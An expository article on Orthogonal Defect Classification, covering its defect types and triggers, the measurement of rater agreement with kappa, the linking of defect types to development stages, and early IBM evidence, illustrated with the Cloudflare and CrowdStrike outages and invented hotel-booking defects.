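# Orthogonal Defect Classification and the measurement of failure classes

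## What it takes to measure a kind of failure

Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC) sorts software defects into a small number of fixed classes and uses the counts to measure the development process. Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center described the method in *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (1992). A defect is a flaw in a software product that calls for a change, whether someone finds it in review, testing or use. A failure class is a category for failures of the same kind. Such categories are easy to invent, but it is harder to find ones whose counts work as measurements, partly because a single defect has several accurate descriptions.

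On 18 November 2025, such a defect caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for other organisations' websites (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*). After engineers changed the permissions on a database, a query that regularly built a configuration file began to return duplicate rows because it did not filter by database name. The program that read the file had room for 200 entries, far more than the 60 or so in normal use. The new file held more than 200, so the program stopped with an unhandled error and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. The worst of the outage ended about three hours later, when engineers restored an earlier copy of the file.

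By symptom, this was a server error, a web status code beginning with 5. By location, it belonged to the Bot Management module, which scores each request to help customers separate people from automated programs. The cause was a query without a filter. The emergency correction was to restore a file. For the longer term, Prince lists handling the company's own configuration files as strictly as files from users, which would class the defect as a missing check on input.

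Each description groups the outage with different failures. A list of symptoms would group it with overloads from hostile traffic, and Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad files alternated. The same list would also record the one defect as two kinds of failure, because customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no error pages, but their traffic received a bot score of zero.

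ODC classifies a defect by its correction, because a programmer who has just finished a repair knows what the repair was. Chillarege and colleagues considered asking programmers where in development a defect had originated, but rejected the idea because programmers would have to step back and conjecture. Their answers would make a good opinion survey but not a measurement. Using the correction requires an extra step, since its meaning (the "defect type") does not identify the stage of development at fault. Someone has to link types to stages and calibrate the link for each process.

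The unit of measurement is the defect, which Chillarege defines in *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control* as a necessary change, even if nobody has made it. One failure can therefore involve several defects. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) covers a crash of the company's security software on Windows machines and lists six findings, including that the code supplied 20 inputs where a definition expected 21, that the program didn't check for reading past the end of the list, and that a validator contained a logic error. Each finding had its own remedy, so the single crash would count as several defects.

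The Cloudflare case also involves a learned model, which produces the bot scores. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical weights set during training, rather than from written instructions. When the scores fell to zero, the fault was in ordinary software around the model, and engineers could repair it in the ordinary way. They can do the same with a fault in training code, the human-written software that prepares data, defines a model and runs its training. If that code reads the wrong column of a table, a programmer can find the line, change it and classify the change, although the model stays the same until someone trains it again. But a learned model can also behave in unwanted ways when the code around it has no faults. For example, a bot detector might keep flagging people who use screen readers, even though no line of the program contains that rule.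 Engineers might add examples and retrain, move the threshold or put a filter after the model, and any of these might stop the behaviour without revealing what had been wrong. The symptom is still easy to record, but the correction no longer identifies a single class of defect.

### Counting defects and reading them

Software organisations already had two ways of learning from defects when ODC appeared. One was the reliability growth model, a statistical model of the cumulative count of defects over time. Analysts plot the count as testing proceeds, giving every defect equal weight, then fit a curve and extrapolate. A flattening curve suggests that testing is running out of defects to find, and analysts use the fitted curve to estimate how many remain or how often the product will fail.

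Chillarege grants that some of these models are quite accurate once calibrated, but their estimates tend to arrive late and give developers little to act on. In one IBM operating-system component, testing found about 800 defects over four periods of 200 days, almost half of them in the last period, when the product should have been stabilizing. The rate of discovery was alarming, and the project clearly needed more people to test and fix, but managers could not tell from the count whether those people would be better used on more testing or on, say, reviewing the design.

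In causal analysis, by contrast, a team that knows the product examines defects one at a time, works out what led to each, and changes its practices to prevent the mistake from recurring. IBM called this the Defect Prevention Process, and Chillarege describes it as very effective and worth its considerable cost. However, it produces explanations, which cannot be added up into a quantity that a manager can track from month to month. Chillarege compares using it on a large project to "studying the ocean floor with a microscope". Someone using this method might have noticed what the 800 reports had in common, but only after reading all of them.

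ODC combines reading defects with counting them. Someone reads each defect just closely enough to assign it a class, and the analysis then uses the share of defects in each class. This works only if the class preserves what the reader learned about the development process.

### Five tests of a failure class

That requirement breaks down into five tests:

1. Independent raters, given the same defect, choose the same class.
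2. Each defect fits one class.
3. The classes cover the cases.
4. The class counts vary with something in the process that produced the defects.
5. The counts support a decision.

Chillarege and colleagues name three requirements for a good measurement system: orthogonality, consistency across phases and uniformity across products. The one-class test comes from orthogonality. They borrow the word from geometry, where independent coordinates fix a point, but within a single list it means that the classes are distinct and mutually exclusive. Bishop and Bailey (1996) set a similar requirement for computer security in *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, where they define a taxonomy as a classification that allows one to identify something uniquely.

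Consistency across phases means a class has the same meaning in a design review as in a system test, and uniformity across products means it has the same meaning for a database as for an operating system. Both must hold before we can test whether how often each class occurs varies with the process. If programmers use "checking" differently during inspection and testing, a rise in checking defects between the two stages is not evidence about the product.

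The 1992 paper adds two conditions that supply the tests on coverage and variation. Its "necessary condition" is that analysts can relate the classes to the process in a way that explains the product's progress. Its "sufficient condition" is that the classes span the process, so that every part analysts want to judge has a class to represent it. A class named "other" would give every defect a place but would not meet this condition, because it represents no part of the process. The paper acknowledges that nobody can guarantee coverage in advance, and its list of defect types grew from five to eight during the pilots.

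Rater agreement and support for a decision are additions to the 1992 requirements, though the 1992 paper touches on both. Its purpose is to give developers feedback they can use, but it does not make usefulness a formal condition on the classes. It argues that raters have little room for confusion when the list of classes is short and the classes are distinct, and that classifying work just completed is "likely to be accurate". El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, replied that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this systematically. They were concerned because, if the class depends on who assigns it, a change in the counts may reflect a change of staff. The usual chi-square tests, which check whether class is associated with some other variable, can also give quite misleading results when the classes are unreliable.

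### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of defects that two raters put in the same class. It flatters the raters, because two people choosing at random will sometimes coincide. Jacob Cohen's kappa, dating from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The formula divides the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Complete agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

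Suppose programmers A and B independently sort the same 100 defects into three classes: assignment (a wrong or missing value), checking (a failure to validate data) and function (a faulty or missing capability that requires a design change).

| | B: assignment | B: checking | B: function | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: assignment | 35 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| A: checking | 12 | 25 | 3 | 40 |
| A: function | 3 | 2 | 15 | 20 |
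| B's total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The two programmers agree on the 75 defects on the diagonal (35 + 25 + 15), so observed agreement is 0.75. Chance agreement is the product of their rates for each class, summed over the classes: (0.40 × 0.50) + (0.40 × 0.30) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.36. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.61.

This calculation estimates chance agreement from how often each rater used each class. If we assume instead that a guessing rater uses all three classes equally often, chance agreement is one third and the coefficient is 0.625. El Emam and Wieczorek considered both versions and preferred kappa because they thought inspectors probably favour some classes.

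Sources differ on whether 0.61 is good enough. El Emam and Wieczorek drew their thresholds from a review of practice in several disciplines. CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/kappa/magnitude* reproduces the bands Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, and *Evaluating inter-rater reliability*, an article on laboratory medicine, reports a stricter set from McHugh.

| Thresholds | Bands | Verdict on 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
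| Landis and Koch | poor at zero, then slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect beyond that | substantial |
| El Emam and Wieczorek | below 0.4 inadequate, above 0.6 good, above 0.75 excellent | good |
| McHugh | up to 0.20 none, 0.21–0.39 minimal, 0.40–0.59 weak, 0.60–0.79 moderate, 0.80–0.90 strong, above 0.90 almost perfect | moderate |

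McHugh argues that "substantial" is a misleading word for 61% agreement in a clinical laboratory, where an error rate near 40% would be serious. This confuses percent agreement with the agreement score, since the programmers above agreed on 75% of defects but scored 0.61. However, the tolerable amount of disagreement does depend on what people will do with the labels. In *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, James (2026) notes that none of these thresholds is universally accepted and recommends reporting a confidence interval with the score.

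Kappa also depends heavily on how common each class is. In the example, 15 of the 25 disagreements are between assignment and checking. Merging those two classes raises observed agreement to 0.90, chance agreement to 0.68 and kappa to 0.69. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case with the same 90% agreement, but each rater passes 90 of 100 items, so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is only 0.44.

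Kappa was lower still in a real case. Two annotators for *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark on passages in news articles that may trigger cognitive biases, agreed on whether a "bandwagon effect" was present in 45 of 50 articles, again 90%, but kappa was 0.23. One had marked three articles and the other four, which implies that they both marked just one article and that their other 44 agreements were about absence. With any rare kind of failure, raters can agree nearly all the time while seldom finding the failure in the same place.

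### Agreement on a class that measures nothing

Merging two classes improved the programmers' kappa by discarding the distinction between a wrong value and a missing check. If they kept merging until only "defect" remained, the single class a reliability growth model starts with, they would agree on all 100. Kappa would then be undefined, because chance agreement would also be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that this happens with any set of identical labels.

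Several classes with a perfect kappa can be just as uninformative. If the programmers sorted defects by whether the report number was odd or even, they would agree every time, and every defect would fit exactly one class. But the counts would stay near half and half whatever happened in design or testing, so no manager could act on them.

James distinguishes reliability, which is consistency in applying a scheme, from validity, which is whether the scheme captures what it is meant to capture. Oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and so can a shared misconception. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, gives the example of student engagement, where annotators may agree closely and an AI system will still systematically miss students who are engaged but quiet. In software, a team whose instructor told them to file every awkward defect under "function"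 would agree with one another, and the function count would partly measure the instruction. Adding raters from the same team would not expose the problem, but comparing the count with something outside the ratings might, such as a known change in the design process that should affect it.

A class can still be useful when raters often disagree about it. The disagreement can come from real ambiguity in the cases, as James notes, and the harm depends on which classes the raters confuse. If a programmer confuses a design defect with a coding slip, readers of the counts will look for the problem in the wrong stage of development, but they will still look in the right one if both classes point to the same stage.

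## The 1992 scheme and its defect types

In ODC, every defect is classified by the same set of attributes, each with a fixed list of values. The defect type is the attribute that describes the correction, and the programmer who makes the correction usually chooses it. Chillarege and colleagues defined eight types in 1992. The table illustrates them with invented defects in a hotel booking system.

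| Type | What needed correcting | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, a global data structure, or an interface to users, other products or hardware, where the correction requires a formal design change | Guests cannot book for a group, and the designers have to add the capability |
| Interface | Communication with another component, module or device driver, for example through a call or a parameter list | The booking module sends the day before the month, but the payment module expects the month first |
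| Checking | Program logic that fails to validate data before using it | The system accepts a departure date earlier than the arrival date |
| Assignment | A few lines of code, such as those that set a starting value | The count of occupied rooms starts at 1 instead of 0 |
| Timing/serialization | The management of shared or real-time resources | Two guests book the last room at the same moment because neither request locks the record |
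| Build/package/merge | A mistake in a code library, change management or version control | The new release contains last month's copy of the pricing module |
| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes | The manual gives the wrong steps for cancelling |
| Algorithm | Efficiency or correctness, through a new algorithm or local data structure but without a design change | A room search takes minutes, and a programmer rewrites it |

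For every type, the programmer also records whether something is missing or incorrect. If the booking system never compares the two dates, the check is missing. If it compares them but turns away guests who stay one night, the check is incorrect. A reviewer can find an incorrect check by reading the code, but to find a missing one, they have to think of a case the code does not handle. Later versions of ODC make this distinction a separate attribute, the "qualifier", and add a third value, "extraneous", for something that should not be there.

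The size of a change does not determine its defect type. Adding the date comparison and correcting the starting count might each take one line, but the first adds a check and the second changes a value. A function defect requires a formal design change, so rewriting the room search counts as an algorithm correction if it can be done without one.

### Why programmers record the correction

Chillarege and colleagues rejected the question "where injected?" for two reasons besides the guesswork it requires. Organisations divide development into different stages, so answers from one do not carry over to another. And if a team has no well-defined process, or changes its process midway to deal with problems, programmers have no stable list of stages to choose from. A fix such as adding a missing lock, by contrast, is the same act whatever process the team follows.

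Some organisations still classify defects by origin. *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial study of defects and their fixes, uses a list of causes that includes requirements analysis errors, database design errors, front-end coding errors and configuration errors. Its example of a database design error is a missing relationship between tables, which makes a query return wrongly joined data. Under ODC, the type of this defect would depend on the repair. If the team redesigned a data structure that the whole product shares, the programmer would record a function defect. If the programmer instead rewrote the query and left the tables unchanged, the record would probably show an algorithm defect, and the counts would not include the design error. A classification by origin would include it, provided that someone had traced the fault back to the database design.

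Classifying a defect by its correction also involves more opinion than the 1992 argument implies. To choose "function", a programmer must judge that the repair needs a formal design change. If the team has a procedure for such changes, the programmer can check whether anyone used it. If the team keeps no written design, a programmer choosing between "function" and "algorithm" is almost deciding whether the fault lay in the design, the kind of question ODC was meant to avoid.

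### From defect types to stages

To use the defect types as measurements, analysts have to link them to stages of development. The stages can overlap and need not follow a strict sequence, but the 1992 method assumes that a team can recognise them. In high-level design, the team decides what the parts of a product must do, and in low-level design, how each part will do it. Reviewers inspect the designs and later the code. Testers then check small pieces separately (unit test), the combined pieces (integration test), the product's capabilities (function verification test) and finally the whole product under conditions like a customer's (system test).

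A stage association links a defect type to the stage or stages it points to. A function defect points to high-level design, even if testers don't find it until system test. A timing defect points to low-level design. The method depends on comparing the stage a defect's type points to with the stage in which the defect is found.

The two conditions in the 1992 paper apply to these associations. The necessary condition is that the classes relate to the process. Chillarege makes this more concrete in his overview, where he says that the distribution of types, meaning the share of defects of each type in a given stage or period, should change as the product moves through the process. If the shares in system test always matched those in design review, nobody could use them to tell an immature product from a mature one.

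The sufficient condition, that the classes span the process, rules out lists with gaps. Suppose a team used only "function" and "assignment". The share of function defects would probably fall as the product matured, so the necessary condition would hold. But the team would have no class for a fault in low-level design, such as the missing lock, and would have to force it into one of the two. Despite its name, the sufficient condition is not enough by itself, because a list could cover every part of a process with classes that nobody can apply. Chillarege and colleagues build it on the necessary condition.

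Neither condition has a numerical test, and the 1992 paper does not specify how much a distribution has to change. Chillarege calls the choice of values an empirical matter, which a team settles by trying a list and comparing the results with what it knows about the project.

### In what sense the types are orthogonal

The types are orthogonal in the sense of being mutually exclusive, so each defect gets only one. Falessi and Cantone (2006), in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, tested this with 112 second-year students and 24 short pieces of code, each containing one planted defect. Students gave a defect one category if they felt sure, and none or two if they did not. On average, 97% of students gave exactly one, with a low of 94% for algorithm defects. Students could therefore nearly always settle on a category, but these figures don't measure whether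 they chose the same one.

The defect types are mutually exclusive, but they are not independent as coordinates in geometry are. Classifying a defect as type function rules out the other seven types, while a point's x-coordinate does not help anyone guess its y-coordinate. The types' shares in a distribution are not statistically independent either, because they add up to 100% and one can rise only if at least one other falls. The comparison with coordinates suits separate attributes better, such as type and trigger (the condition that let the defect surface), since every defect has both. Even there, analysts would have to check the data to find out whether the two vary independently.

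Some of the eight defect types share a process stage. The 1992 paper associates interface, timing/serialization and algorithm defects with low-level design, so an excess of any of them would send a team back to that stage. Under the scheme, teams can merge types that map to the same stages if they do not need the extra detail. One reason to keep them separate is that they tend to surface at different times. Testers would expect many interface defects when they first combine the modules, and many timing defects when the product first runs on real hardware.

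The associations can also differ between users of the scheme. *Bugs in Infrastructure as Code* (Rahman, Elder and colleagues, 2018) adapts them for scripts that set up servers automatically and lists, for each defect type, the activities that a team could improve.

| Type | Activities to improve, in the 2018 adaptation |
|---|---|
| Function | Design, high-level design inspection, function testing |
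| Interface | Coding, system testing |
| Checking | Coding, code inspection, unit testing |
| Assignment | Code inspection, unit testing |
| Timing/serialization | Low-level design, low-level design inspection, system testing |
| Build/package/merge | Coding, low-level design |
| Documentation | Coding, publication |
| Algorithm | Coding, code inspection, unit testing, function testing |

This list mixes the stages where defects arise with the stages where people should catch them. It also moves interface and algorithm defects from low-level design to coding. A team with many interface defects would review its designs if it followed the 1992 associations, but its coding and system testing if it followed the adaptation. Programmers would classify the defects the same way in both cases, so the different advice would come entirely from the mapping. This is why Chillarege and colleagues say each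 process needs its own calibration.

### Expected and observed distributions

Once a team has its associations, it can work out how the mix of defect types should change over a healthy project. If design comes before coding and testing, most function defects should turn up early and few should remain by system test. Assignment defects should peak in unit test and interface defects in integration test. The share of timing defects should rise in system test. Chillarege and colleagues derived these profiles by reasoning about the process. If the shares observed in system test resemble those expected in unit test, they infer that the product entered system test too soon.

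A set of historical counts provides a rough check. Idaho National Laboratory's *Defect Types (ODC)* uses them to help predict how likely software is to fail. The table shows six of its types and each one's share of all defects found by that activity.

| Type | Design review | Code inspection | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 90 (24%) | 372 (16%) | 245 (10%) |
| Interface | 57 (15%) | 221 (10%) | 361 (15%) |
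| Assignment | 26 (7%) | 153 (7%) | 181 (7%) |
| Timing | 13 (3%) | 25 (1%) | 28 (1%) |
| Algorithm | 56 (15%) | 1,215 (53%) | 1,277 (52%) |
| Documentation | 107 (29%) | 58 (3%) | 12 (under 1%) |
| All defects, including types not shown | 375 | 2,292 | 2,464 |

The function share falls from 24% to 16% to 10%, as the 1992 reasoning predicts. The interface share dips and then recovers in testing, which also fits. But assignment stays at 7% throughout, and timing has its largest share in design review, although that share represents only 13 defects. Because the data combine all kinds of testing in one column, a peak of assignment defects in unit test or of timing defects in system test could go unseen. The data support the expected profile for function much better than the others.

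The table also shows that a defect type's share can fall while its count rises. Code inspection found four times as many function defects as design review, but their share fell because the number of algorithm defects grew much faster.

The same thing can happen in reverse. In an invented example, a team expects the shares of defect types in system test to match those of its previous release. Testers have found 200 defects in the new release.

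| Type | Expected share | Expected count in 200 | Observed count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 10% | 20 | 60 | +40 |
| Interface | 20% | 40 | 36 | −4 |
| Checking | 15% | 30 | 22 | −8 |
| Assignment | 15% | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Timing/serialization | 20% | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Algorithm | 15% | 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Build/package/merge and documentation | 5% | 10 | 8 | −2 |

Function defects make up 30% of the total, three times the expected share. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because if each defect independently had a 10% probability of being a function defect, the count would typically fall within about four of the expected 20. An analyst following the 1992 associations would suspect the high-level design and recommend reviewing it again.

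Now suppose that system test of the previous release found 600 defects, of which 60 were function defects. The number of function defects has not changed, but every other type has fallen, from 540 defects in total to 140. If the two releases are similar in size and had similar testing, the most likely explanation is that code inspection and unit test have improved, while the design is about as good as before. A manager would then be wrong to conclude from the shares that the designers' work had deteriorated, although a design review might still be the best use of the team's time, because function defects are now the largest group. To avoid this mistake, the team needs the counts as well as the shares, along with the size of each release and the amount of testing.

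### The inference tree for function defects

Chillarege and colleagues set out the expected peaks in a "principal association table", with a column for each defect type and a row for each stage of inspection or testing. A dot marks a stage where the type's share of defects may peak. The function column has dots at high-level design inspection and function verification test. Analysts expect the share to be low between and after the dots.

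The analyst can build an inference tree from one column. This diagram branches according to whether each stage found too many defects of that type ("high") or too few ("low"). The tree for function has three levels, one for each of the two stages with dots and one for system test, which follows them. Two branches at each level give eight possible paths, each leading to an assessment of the process.

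The 1992 paper works through an example in which the share of function defects is high in the high-level design inspection, low in function verification test, and high again in system test. The unusually large share at inspection suggests a weak design. Few function defects then turn up in function verification test, although its purpose is to exercise the product's functions. If the team had corrected the design after the inspection, there should also be few in system test, but there are many. The analyst infers that the design is still faulty and that function verification test probably missed defects it should have caught, so the recommendation is to overhaul that test.

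A low result at the end is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the earlier results. If the first two were high, it suggests that the team has corrected a faulty design. If they were also low, it suggests that the design had little wrong with it, though three weak rounds of checking would produce the same results.

The high-low-high inference also assumes that the defects found in system test were already present during function verification test. If customers changed their requirements between the two tests, the new function defects could have been introduced after the earlier test, which then could not have found them. The tree uses only the defect shares, so an analyst would need a record of design and requirements changes to tell these cases apart.

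The thresholds for high and low come from experience. One way to put a range around a threshold is to use the method Idaho National Laboratory applied to its own counts. The method starts from a neutral prior, a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.5, then adds the number of function defects to one parameter and the number of other defects to the other. For design review, this gives a beta distribution with parameters 90.5 and 285.5. Its mean is 24%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 20% and 28%. This range assumes that all 375 defects are independent draws from one population. Projects with different designers and products would vary more, so a team that called every share above 28% "high" would raise some false alarms.

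Chillarege and colleagues also wrote algorithms that generate the trees and their inferences from the association table. A team with a different process could change the table and get new trees without working them out by hand. The quality of the inferences would still depend on whether the associations in the table were correct.

### Evidence from the first projects

The idea that defect types carry information about the process came from *Defect type and its impact on the growth curve* (Chillarege, Kao and Condit, 1991), which compared defect types with the shape of the reliability growth curve in an operating-system project. Initialization defects, which are errors in setting things up at the start, were strongly related to the inflection in the curve. Where they made up a larger than average share of defects, discovery tended to start slowly and then speed up sharply.

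According to an earlier theory, this might happen because errors near the start of a program's path hide errors further along. If the booking system crashes while loading its list of rooms, testers cannot reach the payment screen, so they find none of the faults there. When a programmer repairs the start-up code, testers can reach that screen and the defect count jumps. Developers who knew they had many initialization defects could change their test strategy, perhaps by concentrating on the start-up code first. They would also know that a flat stretch early in the curve did not mean the product was sound.

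The study also found many function defects, which led people to question the design process, and the developers agreed in hindsight that it had been poor. The study cautiously concluded that other cause-and-effect relationships were plausible. A year later, the 1992 paper said the study had demonstrated a measurable cause-and-effect relationship. The evidence is an association within a single project, and groups of defects with many initialization errors could have differed in other ways, such as coming from newer code. The study's five defect types had also emerged after several attempts to classify that project's defects, so a good fit to those defects is less surprising than a good fit to a new project's defects would be.

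An early pilot showed what the distribution of defect types could add to a growth curve. Researchers classified samples of defects from each of four periods of testing on the IBM operating-system component with about 800 defects. Function defects made up 10% to 20% of the sample in the first period, 25% in the second, 30% in the third and almost 50% in the fourth. That share should fall in a process that moves from design to code to testing. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that the component needed another look at its design more than it needed heavier testing.

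Here the number of function defects clearly rose along with their share, so the rising share was not just a result of other types becoming rarer. In the last period, half of almost 400 defects were function defects, or nearly 200. The first three periods together produced a little over 400 defects, of which at most about 30%, or roughly 130, were function defects. These counts are estimates from samples.

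The researchers analyzed this pilot in hindsight. They chose the component because they already knew its development had gone badly, and nobody used the distribution to make decisions during development. They did not report how often components without serious problems showed a similar rise. Chillarege says the data could have anticipated the trouble well before the surge in the last period, but the pilot is weaker evidence for early warning than for better diagnosis. The third period probably coincided with function test, when, as the 1992 paper acknowledges, function defects may be expected to increase. The signal became unmistakable in the last period, when the total count was also alarming and the defect types added a reason to look at the design.

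According to the project's post-mortem, the project had slipped by a few releases, key people had left, new people had revived it, and the requirements had kept changing. All of this could produce function defects. A new requirement, for example, may force a formal design change even if the original design was sound. A design review might have helped the new staff understand the product, but it would not have stopped the requirements from changing. The pilot's five defect types did not include one for requirements, so the counts could not show how much of the problem came from them.

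The 1992 paper also reports defect distributions from other stages of development. Between high-level and low-level design, the shares of function and interface defects fell while the share of algorithm defects rose. In code inspection, the share of function defects fell again while the shares of assignment and checking defects rose. Chillarege and colleagues considered both trends healthy, but the distributions from function verification test and system test alarmed them. Interface defects dominated both, function verification test had found few function defects, and assignment defects were still increasing when code inspection or unit test should already have removed them. ODC had been in use for only about a year, so Chillarege and colleagues could not follow any product from beginning to end.

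The paper also cites a comparison of two IBM database systems, DB2 and the older IMS. Assignment and checking defects dominated late in the products' lives, and function defects made up a smaller share in IMS than in DB2. This fits the idea that products have fewer design faults as they mature, but the two systems also differed in ways other than age.

### How the list changed

The list of defect types has changed several times. The 1991 study used five types: function, initialization, checking, assignment and documentation. The operating-system pilot used function, interface, timing, documentation and a combined class for assignment and checking. By the time of the 1992 paper, work with IBM's Mid-Hudson Valley Programming Lab had refined the list to eight types. This version added interface, timing/serialization, build/package/merge and algorithm to the 1991 list and made initialization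 part of assignment.

Timing/serialization was absent at first because the software in the first exercise did one thing at a time, so two operations could not compete for the same resource. Build/package/merge came from the mechanics of large-scale development. Chillarege and colleagues argue that these additions reflect a move from a proof of concept to production and leave the original dimensions intact, since classes such as function and assignment kept their associations. That is true of function, but dropping initialization as a separate type removed the distinction behind the 1991 result. A team using the 1992 list would count a wrong starting value and a wrong value deep in the program as the same type, although only the first is likely to hide other defects.

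Version 5.11, which Falessi and Cantone used in 2006, has seven defect types. It adds "relationship", for problems in the associations among procedures, data structures and objects, and drops build/package/merge and documentation. Later versions of ODC record which work product received the fix, such as code, a build or a document, in a separate attribute called "target". Several type names also expanded to suit object-oriented programming, which organises software into units that combine data with procedures. For example, function became function/class/object. Idaho National Laboratory's list mixes the versions by including relationship and documentation but not build/package/merge.

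Each revision of the defect type list makes it harder to compare results over time. In the Idaho design-review data, 90 of 375 defects, or 24%, are function defects. If a team stopped counting the 107 documentation defects, the function share would rise to 90 of 268, or 34%, without any change in the design. An analyst comparing reviews from before and after the revision would have to recalculate the old shares with the new list.

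### Whether a closed list can reveal a new kind of defect

The 1991 list lacked timing/serialization, so a team using it could misdiagnose defects in software that runs several operations at once. Suppose a programmer adds a lock to stop the last hotel room from being double-booked. Because the fix takes only a few lines, the programmer would probably classify the defect as assignment. As such fixes accumulated, the assignment share would rise and the team would look for careless coding, although the fault lay in low-level design.

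Rahman and colleagues added a class called "other" when they applied the eight types to infrastructure scripts. They also added "no defect", because some of the changes they examined were not repairs. Their example of "other" is a change described only as "minor fixes". The raters could not classify it because the description was too vague, but it may well have been an ordinary assignment defect. So a growing "other" class could mean a new kind of failure or just worse record-keeping, and someone would have to read the entries to find out.

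An unexpected distribution can give a similar hint if it prompts someone to read the defects behind it. This works less well when almost all the defects fall into one class. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Fonseca and Vieira of 655 security defects in six web applications, in which 85.3% were algorithm defects. A new kind of security flaw could appear within a class that large and barely change its share.

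Researchers who want to find new kinds of defect often start without a fixed list. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025), a study of software that manages large groups of programs across many machines, reviews defect taxonomies for blockchain projects, database systems, distributed systems and deep learning. It also describes a taxonomy for infrastructure scripts that researchers derived from 1,448 defect-related changes. This approach can produce a category that nobody anticipated. But the new category is not yet associated with a stage of development, and there is no history showing what share of defects to expect in it, so analysts cannot yet tell whether a given count is high or what to do about it.

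In *ODC Properties*, Chillarege (2010) distinguishes a measurement system from a classification that is "merely a taxonomy". A taxonomy describes defects. He argues that the ODC classes collectively form a measurement system, which can support feedback during development, prediction, and criteria for entering or leaving a stage. In his earlier overview, he warns that because choosing categories seems easy, people often develop schemes without much thought about how they will use them.

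The names of the eight types do not make that difference by themselves. Rahman and colleagues used them to classify defects in scripts from four organisations. Assignment was the largest class, and it was more common than in 26 other software systems. Following the associations, they recommended more code inspection, static analysis (automated checks that do not run the code) and unit testing. However, their assignment class includes syntax and configuration errors, and much of an infrastructure script sets configuration values, so a large share of assignment defects may be normal even when a team inspects and tests its scripts well. To tell whether inspection was failing, a team would need an expected distribution from comparable scripts, and the 26 systems did not include any.

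## Triggers and results in industrial projects

A missing date check is a checking defect whether a reviewer notices it in the code, a tester finds it by entering an impossible date, or a guest enters such a date two years after release and crashes the booking system. The repair is the same each time, so the defect type cannot show how the defect surfaced. ODC records this in a second attribute, the trigger, which Chillarege and colleagues define as the condition that allows a defect to surface.

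Chillarege and Bassin (1995) distinguish triggers from symptoms in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*. A symptom is a sign of failure, such as a hang, an error message or a wrong result, while a trigger is the circumstance that turned a dormant fault into a failure. For example, if thousands of guests search at once, a booking system might hang or quote the wrong price, and it might also hang after a restart for a different reason.

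The person who finds a defect can usually record its trigger right away, before anyone knows what the repair will be. Messmore's *Process Metamorphosis in IBM SSD-SSD* describes an IBM storage division where the reviewer or tester who opened a report entered the trigger, and the programmer who closed it entered the defect type.

Triggers measure testing and review because testers and reviewers create many of the conditions in which defects surface. If nobody restarts the system during testing, nobody will find a defect that appears only after a restart. Trigger counts therefore depend on both what the testers tried and what was wrong with the product. Chillarege and Bassin group triggers by the activity that normally creates the condition. The table shows most of their list, with invented examples.

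| Activity | Trigger | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Review and inspection | Design conformance | A reviewer compares the design with the requirements and finds no group bookings |
| | Backward compatibility | A reviewer notices that the new release cannot open old bookings |
| | Lateral compatibility | A reviewer who knows the hotel's accounting product sees that it cannot read the new invoices |
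| | Concurrency | A reviewer asks what happens when two guests request the same room |
| | Rare situation | A reviewer thinks of a guest who stays through the night the clocks change |
| Function test | Coverage | A tester books one room with ordinary dates |
| | Variation | A tester tries many combinations of dates, some of them invalid |
| | Sequencing | A tester books a room, changes the dates and then cancels |
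| | Interaction | A tester changes the price list while another booking is open |
| System test | Workload/stress | Thousands of simulated guests search at once |
| | Recovery | A tester cuts the database connection and the system fails to resume |
| | Start/restart | The system loses its waiting list when a tester restarts it |
| | Hardware configuration | The system fails on a new model of server |
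| | Software configuration | The system fails after an update to the database |

Chillarege and Bassin assign the trigger "normal mode" to defects that need no special condition to surface. They advise going back to earlier activities before release if system testers find many of these defects, because an inspection or a function test should already have found them.

### Comparing system test with the field

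Because system test imitates customers' conditions, Chillarege and colleagues compare the triggers of defects found there with those of defects that customers report. Ideally the two distributions are similar, and a large difference suggests a gap in the test environment. A team that ships its product to a few early customers can make this comparison before general release and add tests for the conditions it missed.

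Matching distributions are desirable even though good testing should leave few defects of the kinds it covers. Suppose the booking system enters system test with 300 defects, and customers eventually find every defect that the testers miss. The table compares a test that is equally good at finding all three kinds of defect with one that neglects hardware.

| Trigger | Defects present | Even test: found | Even test: left for customers | Uneven test: found | Uneven test: left for customers |
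|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload/stress | 150 | 120 (50%) | 30 (50%) | 120 (57%) | 30 (33%) |
| Recovery | 100 | 80 (33%) | 20 (33%) | 80 (38%) | 20 (22%) |
| Hardware configuration | 50 | 40 (17%) | 10 (17%) | 10 (5%) | 40 (44%) |
| All | 300 | 240 | 60 | 210 | 90 |

In the even test, the testers find 80% of the defects for each trigger, so the trigger distributions in system test and in the field match. In the uneven test, they find only 20% of the hardware defects, so these make up 5% of the defects found in system test but 44% of those found in the field. An analyst would correctly recommend testing on more hardware.

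A match therefore shows that the testers removed about the same proportion of defects for every trigger, but not what that proportion was. If they had found only 20% of the defects for each trigger, the distributions would still match, and customers would receive 240 defects instead of 60. As with defect types, the team needs the counts as well as the shares.

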